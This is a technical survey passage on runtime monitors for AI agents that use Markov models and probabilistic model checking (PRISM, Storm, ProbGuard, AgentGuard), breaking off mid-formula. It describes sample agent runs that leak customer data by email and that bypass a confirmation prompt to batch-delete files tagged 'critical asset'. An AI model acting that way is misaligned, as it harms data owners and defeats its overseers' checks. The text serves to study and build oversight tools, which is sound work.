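# Probabilistic model checking at runtime as a monitor for autonomous AI agents

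## Markov models, safety properties and agent traces

Probabilistic model checking uses a mathematical model of how a system moves between states to calculate how likely the system is to do something, such as fail or leak data. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, date the basic theory to the 1980s and list applications from airbag controllers to cardiac pacemakers. Since 2025, researchers have also applied the method to AI agents as they run. An agent is a program, usually driven by a large language model, that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions, such as reading a file or sending an email. A monitor watches these actions, sorts the agent's current situation into one of a small number of states, and computes the probability that the run will violate a safety rule. If that probability gets too high, the monitor can halt the agent or call in a person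 before a violation occurs.

### What a trace records

A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's actions and observations in one run. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) write it as (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T, o_T), where a₁ is the first action, o₁ is what the agent observed in return, and T is the number of steps. Their traces were 2 to 25 steps long.

In working systems, the trace comes from logging software. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do, has a format for agents. In OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, the record of one request is a tree with an `invoke_agent` entry at the top and, below it, a `chat` entry for each call to the language model and an `execute_tool` entry for each tool the agent ran. By default, the record omits prompts and tool arguments, since these can contain sensitive data, and keeps metadata such as model names, token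 counts and durations. The default record therefore shows that the agent ran a tool, but not which file it opened or what it wrote in an email. If a monitor depends on such facts, the operator has to switch on the fuller record. The format may still change, since OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* have the status "Development".

Why look at the whole trace, when one could simply check each action? Dhodapkar and Pishori give the example of an agent with the task of summarising customer feedback and sharing it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads some emails that contain personal details, saves the material to a working file, and sends it out through an external email service. The message contains the raw customer data. Reading an internal document is ordinary, and so is sending an email; the leak lies in doing one after the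 other. (A reviewer who remembered the earlier steps, or who read the outgoing message, could of course object to the last action. The argument is against checks that see each action without its history.)

Risk can also build visibly during a run before the agent causes harm. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) marks two turns in each of 1,139 agent runs: the turn when the first sign of risk appears, and the turn after which continuing would cause irreversible harm. In one run, the first sign is a notice that some files are tagged "critical asset", and the harmful turn is when the agent bypasses the confirmation prompt and deletes them in a batch. The runs illustrate this pattern but don't show how common it is, because Sun and colleagues had a language model write them, told it to put efficiency before safety, and required a warning sign before every harmful turn.

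Dhodapkar and Pishori come closer to measuring how often violations occur. They ran Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 office and technical tasks in a simulated environment. By their labels, all 100 runs on research and communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of 100 on data handling, compared with 6 of 157 on system administration and debugging. The high figures probably overstate the problem, because the labelling relied on tool names and file sensitivity and could not check what an email contained. An agent that removed private details before sending an email might still be counted as having leaked them.

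### Markov chains and Markov decision processes

To predict an agent's future steps, a monitor needs a model of how runs tend to continue. The simplest model in common use is the discrete-time Markov chain, or Markov chain for short. It has a set of states, an initial state, and a fixed probability P(s, s′) of moving from each state s to each state s′ in one step. The probabilities out of any state add up to 1. Labels on the states, such as "leaked", record which basic facts hold there. The chain is Markov because the probability of each next state depends only on the current state, not on how the system reached it.

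For example, a Markov chain for an agent with access to a store of passwords could have four states: Clean (the agent has read no secret), Holding-a-secret (it has read one), Leaked (a secret has gone out) and Finished (the run ended without a leak). The transition probabilities here are invented for illustration; a real monitor would estimate them by counting transitions in recorded traces.

| From | to Clean | to Holding | to Leaked | to Finished |
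|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Holding | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Leaked | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Finished | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Leaked and Finished are absorbing states, meaning that each returns to itself with probability 1, so the chain never leaves it. Leaked is absorbing because nobody can unsend an email, while Finished is absorbing as a modelling convention.

An agent's language model rereads the history of the run before each action, and the usual way to reconcile this with the Markov assumption is to include the relevant part of that history in the state. The Holding state, for example, records that the agent has read a secret such as a password. Because the agent cannot unread it, the table has no transition from Holding to Clean. Dhodapkar and Pishori's states similarly record the most sensitive data the agent has touched so far and the most powerful tool it has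 used. Whether a handful of states can record enough of the history depends on how the designer defines them.

A Markov decision process adds choice, since each state offers one or more actions, each with its own probabilities for the next state. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) models a coding agent this way. The agent chooses to run the test suite, and the tests then pass, fail or time out with certain probabilities. A policy is a rule that determines which action to take, given the path so far. Fixing a policy that depends only on the current state removes the choices and reduces the process to a Markov chain. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines a chain as a decision process with one choice per state. In the password example, the 0.1 for a leak combines how often the agent decides to send something out with what happens when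 it does. A decision process would keep the two separate, so we could ask about the worst the agent could do.

### Questions in PCTL

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026), a monitor for household agents and self-driving cars, uses this form, requiring that the system never reach a state labelled unsafe on any possible path. The password agent fails this yes-or-no requirement because a path exists from Clean to Holding to Leaked. Almost any agent with useful tools would fail in the same way, so it is more informative to calculate how likely the agent is to follow a bad path.

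Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is the language for putting such questions precisely. Its central device is the operator P, applied to a description of paths. In the notation of PRISM's *The P operator*, part of the manual of a widely used model checker, F means "eventually", G means "always" and U means "until". Four queries on the example cover most of what a monitor needs:

- `P=? [ F "leaked" ]` asks for the probability of ever reaching Leaked. This is eventual reachability.
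- `P=? [ F<=3 "leaked" ]` asks for the probability of reaching it within three steps, which is step-bounded reachability.
- `P>=0.85 [ G !"leaked" ]` asks whether the probability of never leaking is at least 0.85, and the answer is true or false.
- `P=? [ !"leaked" U<=3 "finished" ]` asks how likely the agent is to finish within three steps without having leaked anything before that.

### Solving for the probability of a leak

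Solving a set of linear equations, with one unknown per state, gives the probability of eventually reaching a target state. In *Model Checking Meets Probability*, Katoen assigns target states the value 1, states with no path to a target the value 0, and every other state the average of its successors' values, weighted by the probabilities of moving to them.

Write x(s) for the probability of an eventual leak from state s. Then x(Leaked) = 1 and x(Finished) = 0, and the two remaining equations are

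x(Holding) = 0.5 · x(Holding) + 0.1 · 1 + 0.4 · 0

x(Clean) = 0.6 · x(Clean) + 0.2 · x(Holding) + 0.2 · 0

The first equation gives 0.5 · x(Holding) = 0.1, so x(Holding) = 0.20. Substituting this into the second gives 0.4 · x(Clean) = 0.04, so x(Clean) = 0.10. An agent that has just started therefore has a 10% chance of leaking a secret before it finishes, and an agent that has read a secret has a 20% chance. The `P>=0.85` query is true in Clean, where the probability of never leaking is 0.90, and false in Holding, where it is 0.80.

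Adding up the probabilities of the paths from Holding to a leak confirms its value. The agent may leak on the next step (0.1), stay once and then leak (0.5 × 0.1), stay twice and then leak (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1), and so on; the series sums to 0.2. The separate case for states that cannot reach the target is necessary because without it the equation for Finished would be x(Finished) = x(Finished), which any number satisfies. A program therefore first searches the graph of states for those with no route to the target and sets their values to 0, which makes the solution unique. For N states, the standard elimination method takes on the order of N³ operations, which is trivial for four states and still manageable for thousands.

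Step-bounded questions need no equation solving. Katoen's procedure is to make the target states absorbing, so that a path that has reached the target stays there, and then to push the starting distribution through the table once per step. Leaked is absorbing already. Starting from Clean:

| After | Clean | Holding | Leaked | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
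| 2 steps | 0.360 | 0.220 | 0.020 | 0.400 |
| 3 steps | 0.216 | 0.182 | 0.042 | 0.560 |

Starting from Clean, the agent thus has a 0.042 probability of leaking within three steps and a 0.56 probability of finishing safely. The probability that it is still working is 0.398. Within ten steps, the leak probability is about 0.097, close to the eventual value of 0.10, because a run from Clean lasts 3.5 steps on average.

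The gap between the bounded and unbounded probabilities can be far larger, sometimes because of the model rather than the agent. Dhodapkar and Pishori use a chain with five risk levels, from safe to violated, in which "violated" is the only absorbing state. They find that every agent eventually violates safety if left unsupervised, with probability 1 from every state, and attribute this to accumulated risk never going down. Risk never goes down in the password example either, but the probability there is 0.10 because that chain has a Finished state. Dhodapkar and Pishori's chain has no state for a run that ends well, so a simulated agent continues until it reaches "violated". In the actual traces, 86 of 90 system administration runs ended without a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori sensibly base their monitor on step-bounded probabilities instead, with a horizon of five steps in their main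 analysis. For a chain of this kind, the result depends heavily on the choice of horizon, and an "eventual" probability has little meaning unless the model represents how runs end.

### PRISM and Storm

Nobody has to solve these equations by hand. PRISM and Storm are general-purpose probabilistic model checkers: programs that take in a model and a property, and return a number or a verdict. In PRISM's own modelling language the password example reads:

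```
dtmc

module agent
  // 0 = Clean, 1 = Holding, 2 = Leaked, 3 = Finished
  s : [0..3] init 0;
  [] s=0 -> 0.6:(s'=0) + 0.2:(s'=1) + 0.2:(s'=3);
  [] s=1 -> 0.5:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2) + 0.4:(s'=3);
  [] s>=2 -> 1:(s'=s);
endmodule

label "leaked" = (s=2);
```

The first line declares a discrete-time Markov chain. The keyword `mdp` would declare a Markov decision process instead. Each line beginning with brackets gives a condition on the current state, followed by the possible next states and their probabilities. For the query `P=? [ F "leaked" ]`, the program returns 0.1, the probability from the initial state. If the query contains a bound, such as `P>0.5`, it returns true or false.

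Storm reads the same language. It also accepts several other input formats, including the JANI interchange format and descriptions of fault trees and Petri nets, according to Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*. A user can also supply the transition matrix directly, and a Python interface lets a running program call Storm, which is convenient for a monitor. For a decision process, the user has to ask for the minimum or maximum probability over all policies (`Pmin=?` or `Pmax=?`), and both tools can return a policy that attains it.

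The results are often approximations, because on large models the tools tend to use iterative methods that stop once they reach a set precision. Volk and colleagues show that a loose precision setting can distort the result, using a model of a children's board game with about 22,500 states. Storm computes the best achievable chance of winning as 0.631 at its default precision of one in a million, but as 0.582 when the precision is loosened to 0.1.

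A monitor with only a few states may not need a model checker during the run. The checker's result depends only on the current state, so the designer can compute the value for each state beforehand and store it in a table. Dhodapkar and Pishori do this, and their check takes less than a microsecond per step.

### Checking a trace, checking a model, and doing both

Suppose the password agent has so far gone from Clean to Clean to Holding. Runtime verification compares this trace with a rule, here that the agent must not send out a secret, and finds no violation. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, contrasts runtime verification with methods that try to prove every property in advance, noting that it needs no complete model of the system because it looks at what the system does. Its verdict about the observed run is firm, but, as Koohestani points out, it proves nothing about paths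 the agent did not take.

Classical model checking is done before the agent starts and covers every path the model allows, including paths no one has observed. For the password agent, it yields 0.10. This result holds for the chain, and applies to the agent only as far as the chain describes the agent well.

Predictive monitors combine the two. Wang and colleagues learn a Markov chain from recorded runs. During a new run, their monitor identifies the agent's current state and computes the probability of staying safe from there. Koohestani's AgentGuard, a proof of concept for a program-repair agent, keeps updating its decision process while the agent works and periodically rechecks it with Storm. In the password example, such a monitor would report a leak probability of 0.10 at the start and 0.20 as soon as the agent reads a secret, when plain rule-checking would not yet have found a violation.

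The value of this early warning depends on the kind of harm. If the monitor sits between the agent and its email tool, a simple rule can block a harmful message just before it is sent, and prediction adds little except time for a person to review it. Wang and colleagues consider cases where intervening at the last moment is too late. For example, a car cannot avoid a collision once it is too close to brake. In their household example, an agent puts a pot on the stove and then goes to fetch a package, under a rule that it may not be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The agent can break this rule without taking any further action, so a warning has to come early enough for it to get back within the ten minutes.

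The stove example also shows a limit of the four-state chain. The chain doesn't track time spent in a state, so an agent that has spent twenty steps in Clean gets the same 0.10 as one that has just begun. If the danger grows with time, the state has to include elapsed time.

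## The monitoring loop, from self-adaptive software to AI agents

Years before language-model agents existed, engineers had a similar problem with self-adaptive software, which changes its own configuration while it runs. For example, a cloud platform may add servers when demand rises. Verifying such a system once before release isn't enough, because its behaviour depends on conditions that nobody knows until it is in operation. Engineers responded with runtime quantitative verification, which keeps a Markov model of the system, updates the model's probabilities from observations, and repeats the probabilistic model check when the probabilities change.

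Calinescu and Kwiatkowska (2009), in *Using Quantitative Analysis to Implement Autonomic IT Systems*, built PRISM into a framework for IT systems with components that behave like Markov chains. *Dynamic QoS management and optimisation in service-based systems* (Calinescu, Grunske and colleagues, 2011) introduced QoSMOS, a framework for software that combines online services from several providers. Its designers tried it in simulations and on a remote medical assistance system. Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2012), in *Self-adaptive software needs quantitative verification at runtime*, argued more generally that checking has to continue in operation if software reconfigures itself after release, because a check before release no longer covers what is running.

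### The monitor-analyse-plan-execute loop

The check is one part of a control loop from autonomic computing, a research programme on computer systems that manage themselves. One program, the managed system, does the useful work, and a second, the controller, repeats four stages. The controller monitors the managed system and its surroundings and updates the model. It then uses the model checker to analyse whether the requirements still hold. If they don't, it plans a change of configuration and executes the plan. The loop is usually abbreviated MAPE-K, after the four stages and the knowledge they share, which includes the model and the requirements.

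The loop works only if the model stays connected to the running system. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two directions of connection. In the descriptive direction, a change in the system changes the model, as when a provider becomes less reliable and the controller raises that provider's failure rate in the model. In the prescriptive direction, a change in the model changes the system.

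Calinescu and colleagues write the goal of the loop as S, D ⊨ R, which means that the requirements R follow from the specification S and the assumptions D together. S describes what the software does, and D contains assumptions about its surroundings, such as how often an outside service fails. If D turns out to be wrong, R may fail even though the code has not changed. The controller then looks for a new specification S′ that satisfies R under the corrected assumptions.

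### From a failing alarm to a change of provider

Much of this literature uses the same example, a tele-assistance service for patients at home. A wearable device measures the patient's vital signs and sends them to an analysis service. Depending on the result, the system calls a drug service to change the medication, calls an alarm service to send help, or does nothing. The patient can also press a panic button, which calls the alarm service directly. Several companies offer each service, at different prices and with different failure rates, so the system can switch providers.

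In Calinescu and colleagues' version, the alarm service fails in 4% of calls and the analysis service in 0.15%. Of the analyses that succeed, 12% lead to an alarm. One requirement is that a call to the analysis service should end in a failed alarm with a probability of at most 0.005. For this to happen, the analysis must succeed, the result must call for an alarm, and the alarm must fail. With x for the failure rate of the alarm service and y for that of the analysis service, the probability is

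(1 − y) × 0.12 × x = 0.9985 × 0.12 × 0.04 ≈ 0.0048

and the requirement holds, though only just.

Suppose the alarm service then starts to fail more often, and the controller raises its estimate of x to 0.05. (Calinescu and colleagues use Bayesian learning for this step.) The probability rises to about 0.0060, and the requirement no longer holds. In the planning stage, the controller runs the same calculation for the other available alarm services. A provider with a failure rate of 0.03 would bring the probability down to 0.0036. The controller must also check the other requirements, one of which limits the expected cost of handling a request to 10 units. If the new provider passes, the controller directs future alarms to it.

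*Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019) turned the example into test scenarios for comparing methods. In one of them, a system without adaptation chooses the cheapest pair of analysis and alarm services whose promised failure rates add up to no more than a fixed limit, and keeps that pair whatever happens. The adaptive version records whether each call succeeds, estimates the actual failure rates, and switches to the cheapest pair whose estimated rates meet the limit. In harder scenarios, a new provider or a new kind of service that informs the patient's relatives appears, and the controller has to change the workflow itself.

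The model lets the controller use evidence from one situation to anticipate trouble in another. If the alarm fails after a patient presses the panic button, that failure doesn't itself violate the requirement, which concerns alarms that follow an analysis. But it raises the estimate of x, which also applies to those alarms because they use the same service. Calinescu and colleagues therefore call this a predicted violation, and call it a detected violation if the failed alarm followed an analysis. A monitor for AI agents could use evidence in the same way. If an agent mishandles a password in one kind of task, and the model has a single state for holding a password, the risk estimate rises for every other task that passes through that state. Whether that increase is justified depends on whether the agent handles passwords similarly in those tasks.

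In this example, a small error in x can reverse the verdict. The requirement fails as soon as x exceeds about 0.0417, and x started at 0.04. The controller would need to observe roughly 50,000 calls to tell those two failure rates apart with 95% confidence by counting failures. Runtime verification proves results only about the model, although Calinescu and colleagues write that it can provide "irrefutable proof" that a reconfigured system meets its requirements.

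### Exact checking against simulation

For a single formula like the one above, the calculation is instantaneous. It becomes a burden when the controller must check many possible configurations on the updated model before the next change is due. Weyns and colleagues make timeliness a separate requirement, meaning that the controller must finish its check before the system does anything the previous check did not cover.

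Statistical model checking saves time by replacing the exact calculation with simulation. The checker generates random runs of the model, calculates the share that satisfy the property, and reports it with a margin of error and a confidence level. It doesn't have to store or solve the whole model, so it scales better to large models. However, the result is an estimate even if the model is accurate.

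Weyns and Iftikhar (2019), in *ActivFORMS*, compared the two approaches on a working network of 15 wireless sensors that monitored buildings at the university KU Leuven. The controller could choose among 216 configurations. It had to keep the average loss of data packets below 10% and, within that limit, use as little energy as possible. Each cycle lasted 9.5 minutes, of which 8 were available for checking. The exact method ran PRISM with its default settings. The statistical method estimated packet loss to within one percentage point at 90% confidence, and estimated energy use from 30 simulated runs per configuration. A third method, common in practice, did no checking at all and had every sensor transmit at full power to all its neighbours further up the network. The results are averages from 12-hour runs:

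| | Statistical checking | Exact checking | Full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configurations checked per cycle | 216 | about 8 | none |
| Time used per cycle | 37 s | 480 s | none |
| Packet loss | 4.9% | 6.1% | 2.6% |
| Energy used (coulombs) | 12.5 | 13.3 | 17.2 |

Exact checking ran out of time after covering fewer than 4% of the 216 configurations, so the controller picked the best of those. The network still met its packet-loss target and used only 6% more energy than with statistical checking, presumably because many configurations were nearly as good as the best one. In a system where few configurations are acceptable, a random sample of eight might contain none of them.

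The gap widens with the size of the network. In a separate simulation test with 15 sensors, exact checking took 17.45 seconds per configuration on average, or over an hour for all 216. Statistical checking took 0.168 seconds per configuration for a network of 20 sensors, or 3.6 minutes for all 1,296. With 25 sensors and 7,776 configurations, statistical checking would have needed 26 minutes, but Weyns and Iftikhar reduced this to 6.5 minutes by accepting a larger margin of error. Exact checking also used 500 to 1,800 megabytes of memory, compared with 75 to 100 for statistical checking.

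These figures compare simulation with the simplest form of exact checking, which solves every model from scratch. They don't include the shortcuts described below, some of which were already available in 2011.

Simulation also becomes expensive when the estimate has to be precise. A standard bound, due to Chernoff and Hoeffding, gives the number of runs n that suffices for a margin of error ε at a confidence level of 1 − α:

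n ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

Halving the margin of error therefore quadruples the number of runs, while raising the confidence level adds far fewer. In Weyns and Iftikhar's measurements, tightening the margin from five percentage points to one, at 95% confidence, increased the time per check from 8.4 to 204 milliseconds. That is a factor of 24, close to the 25 implied by the bound. Raising the confidence to 99% with the margin still at five points increased the time only to 14.5 milliseconds.

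Simulation would be a poor choice for the password agent. The bound requires about 18,400 simulated runs to estimate the agent's 10% leak probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, whereas the exact answer takes two short equations. Simulation is even less suitable for rare violations. If the leak probability were 1 in 10,000, a margin of one percentage point would be useless, and estimating the probability to within a tenth of its value would take nearly four million runs. Specialised sampling methods for rare events exist, but ActivFORMS doesn't include them. Exact methods are therefore better for a safety monitor that checks a small model for rare and serious violations.

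### Formulas, partial updates and stored results

One way to speed up exact checking is to do the algebra before the system starts. According to Calinescu and colleagues, Filieri, Ghezzi and Tamburrelli showed in 2011 that a checker can leave the uncertain probabilities as symbols and compute the result as a formula, such as (1 − y) × 0.12 × x. During operation, the controller only has to insert the latest values of x and y, which takes negligible computation however large the original model was. Deriving the formula takes about as long as an ordinary model check but happens only once.

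The password example works the same way. Let a be the probability that the agent moves from Clean to Holding in one step, and d the probability that it moves from Clean to Finished. Let b be the probability of moving from Holding to Leaked, and c from Holding to Finished. In each case the agent otherwise stays where it is. The equation for Holding is

x(Holding) = (1 − b − c) · x(Holding) + b

which gives x(Holding) = b/(b + c). The equation for Clean is

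x(Clean) = (1 − a − d) · x(Clean) + a · x(Holding)

which gives

x(Clean) = a/(a + d) × b/(b + c)

The first factor is the probability that the agent ever reads a secret, and the second is the probability that it leaks a secret once it has read one. The earlier values (a = 0.2, d = 0.2, b = 0.1, c = 0.4) again give 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. If new observations raise b to 0.2 and lower c to 0.3, the monitor computes the new result, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, with a few arithmetic operations.

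A formula also makes it easy to see which estimates matter most. Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi combine quantitative verification with sensitivity analysis in *Supporting self-adaptation via quantitative verification and sensitivity analysis at run time*. In the password example, differentiating the formula with respect to each symbol shows that, near the original values, an error of 0.01 in b shifts the leak probability by about 0.008, while the same error in a shifts it by only 0.0025. An operator with limited time to collect data should therefore concentrate on what the agent does after it has read a secret.

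The weakness of this approach is that the formula depends on the model's structure. Suppose the agent can leak something directly from Clean, for example by forwarding an email with a password in an attachment that the monitor overlooked. The model then needs a new transition, and the old formula is wrong whatever values its symbols take. Weyns and colleagues note that the method suits systems with a fixed structure or few possible configurations, since each new structure may need a new formula. This matters for agents because they can produce action sequences that nobody has seen before. A designer can prepare for some of this by giving every conceivable transition its own symbol, including those with a current estimate of zero, but this makes the formula longer.

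Incremental checking reuses earlier results instead. Kwiatkowska, Parker and Qu developed a version for Markov decision processes, also in 2011. It divides the model into strongly connected components, which are groups of states where each state can reach all the others. A change in one component affects only that component and the components that can reach it. In the password example, each state is its own component because the agent can't return to a state it has left. If only a changes, the checker keeps the value of 0.20 for Holding and recomputes only the value for Clean. If b changes, it has to recompute both. According to Calinescu and colleagues, one implementation cut checking time by up to two orders of magnitude.

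How much this could help an agent monitor depends on the agent. A data leak tends to develop in one direction, so its model splits into many small components. A coding agent goes back and forth between reading, editing and testing, so those states form one large component. If any probability inside it changed, the checker would have to solve nearly the whole model again.

The simplest shortcut is for the controller to store the result for each set of values it checks and look it up if the same values recur. The controller can also use idle time to check configurations it is likely to need next. Weyns and Iftikhar mention both techniques, called caching and lookahead, as ways to make exact checking more efficient.

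### Timings of the agent monitors

The agent monitors have a much easier computing problem than the sensor network. They check one model instead of hundreds of candidate configurations, and that model has at most a few dozen states. Their planning stage is also short because the operator has chosen a response, such as stopping the agent, in advance.

Calling the model checker was slow at first in ProbGuard, the monitor for household agents and self-driving cars. In the household setting, Wang and colleagues measured an average of 430 milliseconds per decision for the probability calculation, compared with 0.07 milliseconds for working out the agent's abstract state and 0.6 for reading and writing data. They then computed the result for every state in advance and stored it in a table, which reduced the total to less than 50 milliseconds even for the largest model they tested.

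| Monitor | Work at each step | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, household agent | Call to PRISM | 430 ms |
| Wang and colleagues, household agent | Lookup in a stored table | 5–8 ms for the smallest models, 13 ms for 8 states, 28 ms for 16, under 50 ms for 32 |
| Wang and colleagues, self-driving car | Full check | 101 ms |
| Dhodapkar and Pishori, office agent | Lookup in a stored table | under 0.001 ms |

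Most of the 430 milliseconds probably goes into calling PRISM and having it read the model. Solving a system of 32 equations takes only about 33,000 arithmetic operations, which an ordinary processor completes in well under a millisecond. Wang and colleagues describe the lookup in the stored table as taking constant time, yet the measured overhead roughly doubles each time the number of states doubles, so something other than the lookup must account for the growth. A leaner implementation of either method could probably be much faster.

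These delays matter little for an agent driven by a language model, because the agent already needs at least one call to its own model before every action. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's experiments, one call to a small language model to judge an action took about 600 milliseconds. Delays matter more for the car, whose driving software runs one control cycle every 100 milliseconds, so a check that takes 101 milliseconds can't keep up. Wang and colleagues suggest running the check once every ten cycles, which they consider frequent enough because the monitor checks for danger several seconds ahead.

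Dhodapkar and Pishori report that the whole check takes less than a thousandth of a millisecond, including sorting the agent's action into a risk category. But fixed rules can sort the action at only 85% of steps, and the monitor calls a language model for the other 15%. If each call takes about as long as the language-model judges in the same study, the average would be nearly 90 milliseconds per step. This would still be several times faster than calling a language model at every step, but far short of the 60,000-fold advantage that Dhodapkar and Pishori report.

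Lookup tables work well enough that running a model checker during operation needs a justification. A fixed chain needs checking only once, so repeated checking is worth the computation only if the model changes.

Neither of these monitors updates its model while running. Wang and colleagues collect their traces before deployment, and Dhodapkar and Pishori estimate their probabilities from a fixed set of training traces. Strictly speaking, both do their model checking in advance and consult the results at runtime. They therefore implement only part of the loop's monitoring, since they track the agent's position but don't check whether the model is still right.

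Deadlines don't change this conclusion. Some of the traffic rules in Wang and colleagues' driving tests require the car to respond within a certain time, for instance to start moving within 100 control cycles of a light turning green. To check such a rule, the monitor combines the Markov chain with a countdown that has 103 possible positions: one for idle, one for violated, and one for each number of remaining cycles from 100 to 0. A chain with 16 states would grow to at most 1,648 combined states. But the combined model is as fixed as the original, and a table of 1,648 numbers is still tiny.

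### AgentGuard

Koohestani's AgentGuard comes closer to the original idea because it learns its model while the agent works. It sits between the agent and the person responsible for it, and its four components correspond roughly to the older loop.

The first component records what the agent does, including its calls to the language model, its use of tools and the results, and translates this record into events, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The second component, the online learner, counts these events and maintains a Markov decision process whose probabilities are the observed frequencies. The third passes the current model to Storm, which computes the answers to questions the developer wrote beforehand. The fourth displays the results on a dashboard and can alert a person or trigger an automatic response if a value crosses a threshold.

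In the Python implementation, the developer defines the states, actions and questions in a configuration file, separate from the agent's code, and adds a function call to the agent that reports each transition. These reports go into a queue. A background process works through the queue, updates the model, translates it into PRISM's language and calls Storm at intervals. The agent doesn't have to wait for the analysis, but a warning may arrive after the agent has taken its next action. To stop a data leak, the monitor would have to hold the action back until the check is complete, as Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor does.

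Koohestani illustrates the system with RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes bugs using 14 tools. Its states include understanding the bug, collecting information and trying to fix it. A run ends in either success or failure. The learner might infer that, after forming a hypothesis, the agent searches the code base 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls the other 25%. Storm can then estimate how likely the agent is to find a fix and how many more cycles it will need. If the expected number of cycles is very high, the agent may be stuck in a loop, and the operator can stop it before it uses up its budget.

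The success probability that AgentGuard computes with Storm is an upper limit, because it is the maximum over all policies and RepairAgent doesn't necessarily follow the best one. It doesn't depend on the learned 75–25 split between tools. To predict what RepairAgent will do, the monitor would need a Markov chain that includes how often the agent chooses each action.

AgentGuard is a proof of concept. Its design shows that a developer can connect the parts of the loop to an existing agent with modest changes to the code, but Koohestani reports no measurements of how many failures it detects, how often it raises false alarms, or how long its checks take. The example concerns wasted effort more than harm. Koohestani expects repeated checks of the entire model to require a lot of computation for complex agents and proposes incremental checking instead.

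### The agent as the unknown

In the tele-assistance example, the engineers had designed the workflow, so they knew that an alarm could follow an analysis and that nothing else could come between the two. They didn't know how often a provider's service would fail or how many patients would need an alarm, because these depended on the software's surroundings. In terms of the earlier formula, they knew S and estimated D. Calinescu and colleagues state that they are concerned with changes in D.

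With an AI agent, the greater uncertainty lies in S. A call to the email service may succeed every time, but the agent may or may not decide to send the email. The agent composes its workflow as it runs, so no diagram can show it in advance. The monitor's developer has to infer even the list of possible transitions from recorded runs. A new version of the underlying language model, or a few extra sentences in the instructions, could change many of the probabilities at once. In the older self-adaptive software, a typical change affected one provider's failure rate and left the rest of the probabilistic model the same, which is what incremental checking takes advantage of.

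Earlier researchers were aware of this boundary. In 2012, Calinescu and colleagues listed as an open problem how far one could learn a model of a component from its outward behaviour alone. Their preliminary work assumed that components behave in a regular way, and the successful tests were on Java data structures. Weyns and Iftikhar assume that the engineers have, or can get, the system knowledge needed to build the models. They also exclude from the scope of ActivFORMS any systems "with entities that pursue their own goals", arguing that these raise separate questions of trust.

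The events are also harder to observe. A controller can record whether a call to an alarm service succeeds, but when an agent sends a summary of customer feedback, the log doesn't show whether the message is harmless or a leak. Somebody has to decide which facts about a run make up its state and write the code that recognises them in a stream of tool calls. AgentGuard leaves this work to the developer, and Koohestani lists automating it as future work.

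## Turning tool calls into abstract states

A Markov chain's probabilities come from counting repeated transitions, but agents rarely repeat a whole run. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) found that 82% of 2,000 recorded runs of the coding agent SWE-agent followed a sequence of activities that occurred only once. A monitor must therefore treat many different situations as the same abstract state, so that transitions repeat often enough to count. Leaving out a fact makes counting easier but may hide a difference in risk. For example, an agent that is about to send an email after reading payroll data should not share a state with one that has read only the company's public website.

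Researchers have tried several ways of choosing which facts to keep. Some write the conditions by hand, some keep a running record of how risky the run has become, some let an algorithm choose, and some use only the name of the last tool call.

### Conditions written by hand

Predicate abstraction defines the states through a list of yes-or-no conditions, called predicates. With predicates φ₁, …, φₙ, the abstract state of a concrete situation v is the list of answers

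s(v) = (φ₁(v), φ₂(v), …, φₙ(v))

with 1 for yes and 0 for no. There are at most 2ⁿ such states, however many concrete situations exist.

Wang and colleagues use this method in ProbGuard. For the household agent that leaves a pot on the stove, the three predicates are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for at least the permitted time. Suppose the limit is ten minutes, and the agent went out to the porch four minutes ago with the stove on. The monitor records this as (1, 0, 0). If the agent is still outside six minutes later, the record becomes (1, 0, 1), the unsafe state. Once every recorded step has a label like this, the chain can be learned by counting transitions. In Wang and colleagues' data, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on in 31 of 184 steps, so that transition has a probability of about 0.17.

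The designer also removes combinations that cannot occur. An agent can't be in the kitchen and have been away from it for ten minutes, which eliminates two of the eight states. A second function lists forbidden transitions. In the driving version, for example, a car that has collided can't go on to reach its destination. When traces are scarce, ProbGuard assigns a small probability to transitions it has never observed, and the list keeps it from assigning any to impossible ones. All this took about 200 lines of Python for the household agent and 250 for the car.

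ProbGuard takes its predicates from the safety rule, which saves work but can leave out facts that matter for prediction. For instance, the state is (1, 0, 0) both one minute and nine minutes after the agent leaves the kitchen. The third predicate doesn't help, since it becomes true only once the agent has broken the rule. The designer would have to think of a further predicate, such as "away for at least five minutes", to separate the two cases.

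The method also applies to software agents. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) applies predicates to the agent's whole transcript. Examples include whether the agent has permission to write files, is inside a protected directory, or has made an irreversible call. The designer can also divide one tool into several actions according to its arguments. Deleting a file in a scratch folder and deleting one in a protected folder can then count as different actions, even though the log shows the same tool name.

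### A running record of risk

Dhodapkar and Pishori use the same three facts for every office or technical task. The first is the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, on a five-level scale from none to credentials. The second is the most powerful kind of tool it has used, on a four-level scale: reading, writing files, running code and using the network. The third is whether its actions are fully reversible, partially reversible or irreversible. Together they give 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations.

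If the current state is (d, t, r) and the next action has the ratings (d′, t′, r′), the new state is

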